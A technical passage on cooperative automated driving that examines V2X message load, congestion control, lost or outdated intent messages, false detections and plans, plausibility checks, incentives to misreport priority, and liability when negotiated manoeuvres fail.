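A trial could settle much of the dispute if it reported safety and delay at several penetration rates, which none of the public-road tests in Ulm or Braunschweig did. The organisers could use one busy junction where roadside sensors track every vehicle, and switch the cooperation on and off in randomly chosen hours with a known number of equipped cars. They would report delay separately for equipped and unequipped vehicles and for each road, since average delay can fall even when drivers on the main road are delayed more. Crashes are too rare at one junction to be a useful measure of safety,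 so the organisers would record how often vehicles came within a second of each other and how often someone braked hard.

The size of such a trial depends heavily on the participation rate. If waiting times have a standard deviation of 6 s, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the optimiser's saving of about 0.6 s per vehicle at 40% participation would need some 1,600 vehicles with cooperation and as many without. That is less than three hours of traffic at the simulated flows. Detecting the 0.03 s saving extrapolated to 10% participation would take more than half a million vehicles in each condition, or more than 850 hours of traffic in all. The true numbers would be higher because the waiting times of cars in the same queue are correlated.

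The trial should also run for months, with the same commuters passing through, to find out whether they learn to take advantage of cars that yield. A driverless taxi company could run part of it sooner because it has many cars in a small area. It could switch coordination among its own vehicles on and off at random and publish how often they blocked each other or anyone else. When only 10% of vehicles are equipped, the more promising comparison is between cars with and without roadside detections, because every equipped car can use them on every approach, regardless of which other vehicles are nearby.

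## What happens when messages are late, lost or false?

As more vehicles take part, they can cooperate in more encounters, but more transmitters compete for the same radio channel and each receiver must trust more senders. Most of the tests described so far assumed that messages arrived instantly, complete and true. On the road, radios drop messages, cars change their plans after sending them, and a sender may be faulty or dishonest.

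### How much data each kind of message needs

Vehicles within radio range of each other share a channel, so a long message from one car leaves less transmission time for the others. The heaviest kind of sharing creates more than 700,000 times as much load per sender as the lightest.

| What a vehicle sends | Load per sender | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on its own speed and acceleration, 51 bytes once a second | 0.4 kbps | Wang and colleagues |
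| Planned trajectory, 329 bytes, one to ten times a second | 3 to 26 kbps | Molina-Masegosa and colleagues |
| Object list | 90 kbps | CooperDrive |
| Selected learned features, 5 kilobytes per frame, ten frames a second | 400 kbps | SRA-CP |
| Raw lidar points | 60,000 kbps | COOPERNAUT |
| Complete learned features | about 300,000 kbps | SRA-CP |

The motorway simulations used a channel of 6,000 kbps. If messages could fill it without gaps, it could carry object lists from 66 vehicles or trajectories from about 230, each sent ten times a second. Sharing trajectories therefore has a clear advantage on a crowded channel, but a smaller one than the table suggests, because each car has to send its own trajectory, whereas ten cars that see the same truck don't all need to report it.

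Size also affects whether a message arrives. In *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues encoded the same intent both as the 51-byte set of limits and as a list of the stretches of road that the car would occupy at successive moments. The list took 431 to 1,231 bytes, depending on how finely it divided time. On two Michigan motorways, the longer messages were lost more often as the distance between sender and receiver grew. The list is easier to use because the receiver doesn't have to calculate the possible motions itself, but it is less likely to arrive over a weak link.

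### Fresh plans or a quiet channel

A car that sends its plan less often uses less of the channel but gives nearby cars older information. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues compared a fixed rate of ten messages a second with their two sending rules, one triggered by risk and the other by a change of plan. When the maximum interval between messages was 1 s, cars under the plan-change rule sent one message a second 95% of the time. At the fixed rate, the channel was busy up to 66% of the time in the densest traffic.

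Standard European radios also have congestion control, software that measures how busy the channel is and holds messages back. The reactive version lowers the sending rate in steps, and the adaptive version adjusts it to reach a target load. Both work regardless of what a message contains, so they can delay the request or reply that two cars need to agree on a manoeuvre. At 10 vehicles per kilometre per lane, a car waited about 100 milliseconds on average for the other car to answer its request. The table shows how much longer it waited at 40 vehicles.

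| Sending rule | No congestion control | Adaptive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ten a second | +20% | +54% | +172% |
| Risk | +12% | +40% | +171% |
| Plan change | No increase | No increase | No increase |

Congestion control slowed agreements in this test but did not prevent them, since even the worst case, about 270 milliseconds, is well within the one-second limit on a negotiation. The plan-change rule left receivers with the oldest information of the three but produced the fastest agreements. An old plan does no harm while its sender is following it, and important messages get through sooner on a quiet channel.

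This rule suits motorways, where cars seldom change their plans. At a city crossing, one pedestrian stepping off the kerb could make ten cars revise their plans at once, filling the channel just when other cars most need the new plans. The rule also compares each new plan with the last one the car sent, whether or not anyone received it. If the message with the changed plan is lost, the rule does not make the car resend it until the longest permitted interval has passed, which was 1 s in one version and 9 s in the other.

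### A plan that is 0.8 seconds old

Suppose the car on the main road in the worked merge example is 120 m from the conflict zone and broadcasts a plan to hold its speed of 13.4 m/s. Immediately afterwards it starts to brake, but the message with the new plan is lost. After 0.8 s the ego vehicle still has the old plan.

The gap between that plan and reality depends on how hard the car brakes. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, simulate cars that brake at 2 m/s² to make room for others, and they treat 3 m/s² as the limit for comfortable braking. The hard stop in the earlier stopping-distance example was at 6 m/s².

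| Braking | Position error after 0.8 s | Speed error after 0.8 s | Position error after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 0.6 m | 1.6 m/s | 9 m |
| 3 m/s² | 1.0 m | 2.4 m/s | 13.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 1.9 m | 4.8 m/s | 25 m |

The position error follows ½at², so at 0.8 s it is still less than half a car's length. The plan's error over the next few seconds, the period the ego vehicle needs it for, is much larger. Braking is harmless here because the car only reaches the zone later. If the car instead speeds up at 3 m/s² for those 0.8 s and then holds 15.8 m/s, it is only a metre ahead of its plan at that point, but it will reach the zone after 7.7 s instead of 9.0 s. The ego vehicle needs 7.4 s to clear the zone, so its margin shrinks from 1.5 s to about 0.2 s.

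A detection of the same age would place the car 10.7 m behind its true position. If the receiver corrected for this by assuming constant speed, it would make the same errors as the outdated plan. The ego vehicle can notice the change with its own sensors if it has a clear view of the car. Otherwise, it has to rely on the car's status messages or on other vehicles' reports.

### Intent messages with an expiry time

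The merge rule that Wang and colleagues tested at Mcity uses a sender's announced limits only until their horizon ends, then assumes the sender accelerates as hard as it can. If no newer message arrives by then, the receiving vehicle applies this worst case to its whole forecast and decides as if it had never received an intent message. A lost message can therefore make the receiving vehicle wait unnecessarily, but can't make it go when it should have waited.

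In the worked merge, the other car is 120 m away and announces that it will drive at most 13.8 m/s. The ego vehicle may go first only if that announcement is valid for at least another 3.5 s. If messages are sent once a second and each covers the next 10 s, five in a row could be lost without changing the decision. If each covers only the next 5 s, a single lost message could make the ego vehicle yield.

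Wang and colleagues measured how many messages arrive on real motorways. One car drove along US-23, a rural road in southeast Michigan, and sent its intent ten times a second to a car parked at a rest area. Delivery stayed fairly high up to about 200 m and then fell gradually, though some messages arrived from 1,000 m. On an urban stretch of I-275, with denser traffic, buildings and overpasses, delivery fell sooner and more steeply. A car at 30 m/s covers 200 m in under 7 s, less time than the worked merge takes, so at motorway speed the ego vehicle has to decide while the other car is still far enough away that messages begin to go missing.

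The team then used these delivery rates in a simulation of a motorway entrance in Ann Arbor where cars merge from a stop sign. The other car started 450 m from the conflict zone. As at Mcity, a later warning against merging ahead of the other car leaves the driver more time to take the gap.

| What the merging car receives | Warning after |
|---|---|
| Status messages only | 3.1 s |
| Intent ten times a second, 5 s horizon | 4.3 s |
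| Intent ten times a second, 10 s horizon | 5.2 s |

Wang and colleagues also varied the delivery rate directly, with 500 simulated runs for each setting. With ten messages a second and a 5 s horizon, the warning time hardly changed between 100% and 20% delivery. That is plausible, because at 20% a message still arrives every half second on average and each is valid for 5 s. Lost messages mattered more when the car sent fewer of them. A longer horizon helped at every rate, but the gains shrank beyond 10 s and ended at about 20 s, when one message covered the whole merge. The team suggests that cars with a good link could send long-horizon messages less often to leave the channel free.

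There are two reasons to expect less benefit on real roads. First, the simulated sender took its limits from a recording of the car's later motion, so even a 20 s forecast was exactly right. A real driver can't promise much about the next 20 s, so the limits would have to be wide enough to cover the uncertainty, which would make them less useful. Second, the runs with fixed delivery rates treated every loss as independent. A truck that drives between two cars could block many messages in a row, and a long horizon helps much more with such a gap than a high sending rate does.

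### Late and misplaced detections

A shared detection describes a car only at the moment of measurement, so it loses value from then on. Suppose the reported car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. The common test counts a detection as correct if the area shared by the reported and true boxes is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A shift of more than 1.5 m along the car's length fails this test, and a car travelling at 13.4 m/s moves 1.5 m in 0.11 s. The limit for a sideways shift, which an error in the sender's own position or heading can cause, is 0.6 m.

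According to Häfner and colleagues, the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP specifies a latency of less than 100 milliseconds for communication between vehicles, and less than 20 in certain cases. Sensing and processing add further delay. Moving each bounding box forward at its reported speed to make up for the delay removes most of the resulting error for a steadily moving car, but it can't remove an error in the sender's position.

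In the ITS Fairy experiments, Wang and colleagues simulated a lane merge, randomly discarded up to 80% of the server's messages about hidden vehicles, and varied how often the server checked for conflicts. The table gives the median across encounters of the lowest time to closest approach, with 80% of messages missing.

| Speed | No help from the server | Server checks ten times a second | Server checks once a second |
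|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 0.01 s | 5.49 s | 2.29 s |
| 100 km/h | 0.04 s | 4.68 s | 0.04 s |
| 120 km/h | 0.08 s | 3.61 s | 0.08 s |

With ten checks a second, about two messages still got through every second, and one usually arrived in time. With one check a second, a vehicle could expect only one message every five seconds, and at 120 km/h it covers 33 m between checks. In each encounter, either a message arrived early enough and the vehicle kept most of its extra time, or none did and the vehicle was no better off than without the server. Receivers also delete objects whose entries are more than a second old, so each message helps only briefly.

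These losses were independent too, and the team did not simulate the radio channel. Still, a car that misses every intent message waits longer than necessary, whereas a car that misses every detection drives on towards something it can't see and is safe only if its planner was already allowing for the blind spot.

When a link is blocked or the receiver is too far away, a vehicle in between can relay the message. *LAST-V2X* (2026) tested this with three simulated vehicles in a line, in which the first brakes hard, out of radio range of the third and hidden from it by the second. When the second vehicle relayed the warning, the third braked 1.5 s after the first, and none of ten runs ended in a collision. Without the relay, the third braked after 3.5 s, and seven of ten runs ended in a collision. However, each relayed message takes up the channel a second time.

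### Sending only what the receiver needs

ITS Fairy limits the load by choosing which objects to send to each recipient. It can do this without querying the vehicles, because they already broadcast lists of what they detect and the server collects them. The team did not measure how much data traffic this saves compared with forwarding every nearby object.

SRA-CP, the framework by Liu and colleagues, has no server, so the vehicles arrange the exchange among themselves:

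1. Every vehicle continuously broadcasts its position, its speed and a summary of the area it can see.
2. The ego vehicle works out its own blind spots and estimates which of them could hide something dangerous to it. If there are none, it asks for nothing.
3. Otherwise it picks a neighbour whose visible area covers the dangerous blind spot, and sends that neighbour its position, the blind spot and the risk estimate.
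4. The neighbour returns learned features for the cells that are hard to perceive or risky, up to the data limit.

On OPV2V, a simulated dataset, the ego vehicle's own sensors detected objects with a risk score above 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with an average precision of 0.736. Sending every feature raised this to 0.841, and SRA-CP reached 0.832 with a fifth of the data. A fifth of 300 Mbps is still 60 Mbps, far more than the vehicle radios in the COOPERNAUT tests could carry. At 5 kilobytes per frame, which those radios could carry, precision was 0.787, about half of the gain from sending every feature.

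Liu and colleagues used their own formula to judge which objects were risky. It weights distance at 50%, relative speed at 30% and closeness to an intersection at 20%. They trained SRA-CP on the same scores, which gave it an advantage over the rival method, which chose cells by visibility alone. The request also adds a round trip before any data arrives. This delay hardly matters for a car still 60 m from a crossing, but when a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a van, a neighbour that broadcasts its detections without being asked will be faster.

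### What a digital signature proves

The radio link can accidentally lose or delay messages, and a receiver can often recognise this from a missing or old time stamp, but a false message looks like any other. Vehicles guard against some false messages by signing what they send under the IEEE 1609.2 standard. The sender computes a signature from the message with a secret key, and the receiver checks it with the public key in the sender's certificate. A valid signature proves that an approved device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way.

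A valid signature doesn't prove that a message is true. A car with a misaligned sensor signs its wrong detections just as validly as its right ones, and so does a car whose owner has tampered with it. In *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*, Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022) examined SAE's manoeuvre protocol for such weaknesses. They found 16 threats and rated eight of them high-risk, mainly because the attacks needed no special hardware and some could endanger lives. Signatures still help, because a false message carries the sender's certificate, which others can report.

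Receivers therefore also need plausibility checks, which compare a message with other evidence. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) distinguishes these from misbehaviour detection, which looks for a pattern of failed checks by the same sender over time. One failed check is usually not enough to show that a sender is misbehaving, because sensors on both sides make errors.

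| False message | Likely harm | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of a road user who isn't there | Needless braking | The receiver's own sensors and other vehicles' reports |
| Report that hides a real road user | A collision | Other vehicles that can see the same place |
| False plan | The receiver goes when it should wait | The sender's movement, once it departs from the plan |
| Broken agreement | The receiver is already under way | Continued monitoring, and a way to back out |

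### Checking detections against other witnesses

The harm from a false detection depends on the planner. In CooperDrive, an additional object can only lower the speed limit that the van sets itself, so a report of a car that isn't there could make the van stop but couldn't make it proceed when it otherwise wouldn't. Reports that remove objects or mark a blind spot as empty are more dangerous, and a vehicle needs better evidence before using them to drive faster.

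That evidence has to come from a third party, because the receiver needs help with areas it can't see. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) proposes that cars broadcast maps of which areas are free and which are occupied. If one car marks an area as free and another marks it as occupied, the receiver treats the area as unknown. It then checks the detected objects against the combined map to find any reported car in an area that everyone marks as free. If only one car besides the sender reports on an area, the receiver can detect a contradiction but can't determine which report is wrong. At low penetration rates, there will often be only one such car, or none.

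Small errors are harder to detect than invented cars. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), existing defences detected fewer than 13% of false reports designed to be inconspicuous. A new check that concentrates on the objects that affect the car's plan detected 58% to 84%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applies to every object and one object in a thousand is false, the check would raise roughly 60 to 86 false alarms for each false object it detected. It would therefore be reasonable for a car to slow down a little after an alarm, but not to stop trusting the sender.

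### Plans that nobody can check yet

A vehicle that receives another vehicle's plan cannot check it directly with its sensors, because the plan describes something that has not happened yet. Häfner and colleagues point out that the receiver can only project its current measurements forward and see whether the plan is possible. They regard this as a major change from today's V2X warnings, which a human driver or other sensors can confirm before anyone acts.

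Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 13.4 m/s and announces that it will stop at the line. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 30 m to stop. Until the car is 30 m from the line, other vehicles cannot tell from its motion whether the announced plan is true. If the plan is false, the car's failure to slow down then reveals this, but the car is only 2.2 s from the line. An ego vehicle that relied on the plan may already be in the conflict zone.

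A false promise not to accelerate is easier to detect than a false trajectory, because the car breaks the promise as soon as it accelerates. This is another reason to prefer such limits to complete trajectories. CoSel relies fully only on senders that are stationary or will stop, which protects against a sender that is unable to keep its promise but not against one that deliberately makes a false promise.

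Monteuuis and colleagues suggest that a receiver immediately check its camera for the manoeuvring vehicle and its map for the lane. It can also reject a request that would put two vehicles in the same place at the same time. Later, it can compare the plan with the sender's status messages. A dishonest car could falsify both to match, so the comparison is more convincing when the receiver measures the movement with its own sensors.

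Rules that seem obvious also need exceptions, since a planned speed far above the limit is suspicious from a car but normal from an ambulance. Other vehicles also can't tell from one encounter whether a car that refuses a request is being obstructive or has a good reason. Monteuuis and colleagues would look for repeated refusals, but vehicles change identities to prevent tracking, which may also keep others from recognising a habitual offender. An authority that collects reports and can link the identities would be better able to recognise one. As of 2022, the European specifications for detecting misbehaviour covered status messages and hazard warnings but not yet manoeuvre messages.

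### Announcing a plan that does not yield

A car can also gain an advantage by announcing a true plan. Suppose two automated cars reach a narrow gap together. Each would rather go first, but would rather yield than crash. If one announces that it will not slow down, and is committed to that plan, the other's best response is to yield. A manufacturer could build this behavior into every car it sells. Plausibility checks would not detect it, because the cars do exactly what they announce.

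To counter false plans, receivers should keep to the priority set by traffic law, where it gives one car priority, whatever another car announces. SAE's definition of intent sharing gives the sender no right to the space it plans to use. Cars have the strongest incentive to lie where the order of passing depends on what they report about themselves. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) analyses a junction whose manager grants slots in the order of the passing times that cars report. Only the car itself knows its earliest possible and preferred times, and cars with conflicting interests may misreport them. The paper works out how such cars would behave and designs a mechanism under which none gains by misreporting.

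Reports of urgency have the same problem. In simulations of a four-way junction, *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) found that if the junction favours drivers who value their time more and charges them nothing, a driver always has a reason to exaggerate. Paying drivers who have to wait can reduce that incentive, as in the auctions described earlier. *Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations* (2018) considers inspection instead, modelling a motorway with priority lanes where vehicles can misreport their class. The operator can verify a vehicle's class only through a costly inspection, and it fines those it catches misreporting.

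Fines are an awkward way to deter false claims that gain only a small advantage. If a false claim saves five seconds, worth perhaps 5 cents to the passenger, and inspectors check one claim in a thousand, the fine has to exceed $50 to make lying unprofitable. Honest sensor errors would sometimes lead to the same fine. It is simpler to base right of way on things that other vehicles can measure, such as distance and speed, and to accept claims of urgency only from vehicles with a certificate that proves it.

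### When an agreed manoeuvre fails

In the negotiation example, the car on the main road agreed to hold 13.4 m/s for five seconds so that the ego vehicle could merge ahead of it. If the car breaks the agreement and starts accelerating at 3 m/s² to 20 m/s within the first 3.1 s, it can reach the conflict zone before the ego vehicle has left it. If it starts later, there is no conflict, because the ego vehicle clears the zone in 7.4 s, before the car can arrive.

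The ego vehicle started 30 m before the zone. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², it can still stop short of the zone as long as it notices the breach within about 4.2 s of setting off. That leaves it at least 1.1 s to detect any breach that matters, and by then the other car is more than 3 m/s too fast. The agreement is therefore safe even if the other car breaks it, as long as the ego vehicle keeps watching. An ego vehicle waiting at the edge of the zone would have no such margin, because it enters the zone as soon as it moves off. Planners could run this calculation before accepting an offer and reject any agreement the vehicle could not back out of in time.

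Agreements can also fail through no fault of either car, because traffic ahead changes and the manoeuvre is no longer useful or possible. *When Cooperation Should End* adds a cancellation message to the SAE protocol. If the requesting car no longer benefits from the lane change, it sends a cancellation every 100 milliseconds, and the other car stops making room and returns to broadcasting its ordinary plan. In simulated motorway traffic, this halved the average time that cars spent in unsuccessful manoeuvres. Both cars were free sooner for other agreements, and the number of successful agreements rose. As in the team's earlier study, the simulated cars had an almost ideal forecast of the traffic, so real cars would sometimes cancel too late, or cancel a manoeuvre that would have worked.

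If a crash follows, it is unclear who is responsible. Häfner and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the legal side of V2X had been largely neglected, and that it was an open question what happens when one vehicle acts solely on messages from another. They contrast this with one type of automated valet parking in Germany, in which the car carries out instructions from the car park. The Federal Motor Transport Authority published requirements for such systems in 2022, and if an accident happens while one is operating, the infrastructure operator is liable, not the carmaker.

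Two cars that negotiate have no such operator. The ego vehicle's manufacturer can argue that the other car promised to hold back, and the other manufacturer can reply that a promise over the radio doesn't excuse pulling out in front of a moving car. Signed messages would help an investigator establish what each car had promised and when, but not why a car broke its promise. A car has to be free to break one when a pedestrian steps out, so the records would also need to include what its sensors detected at the time, and manufacturers would have to agree in advance on which reasons justify breaking a promise.
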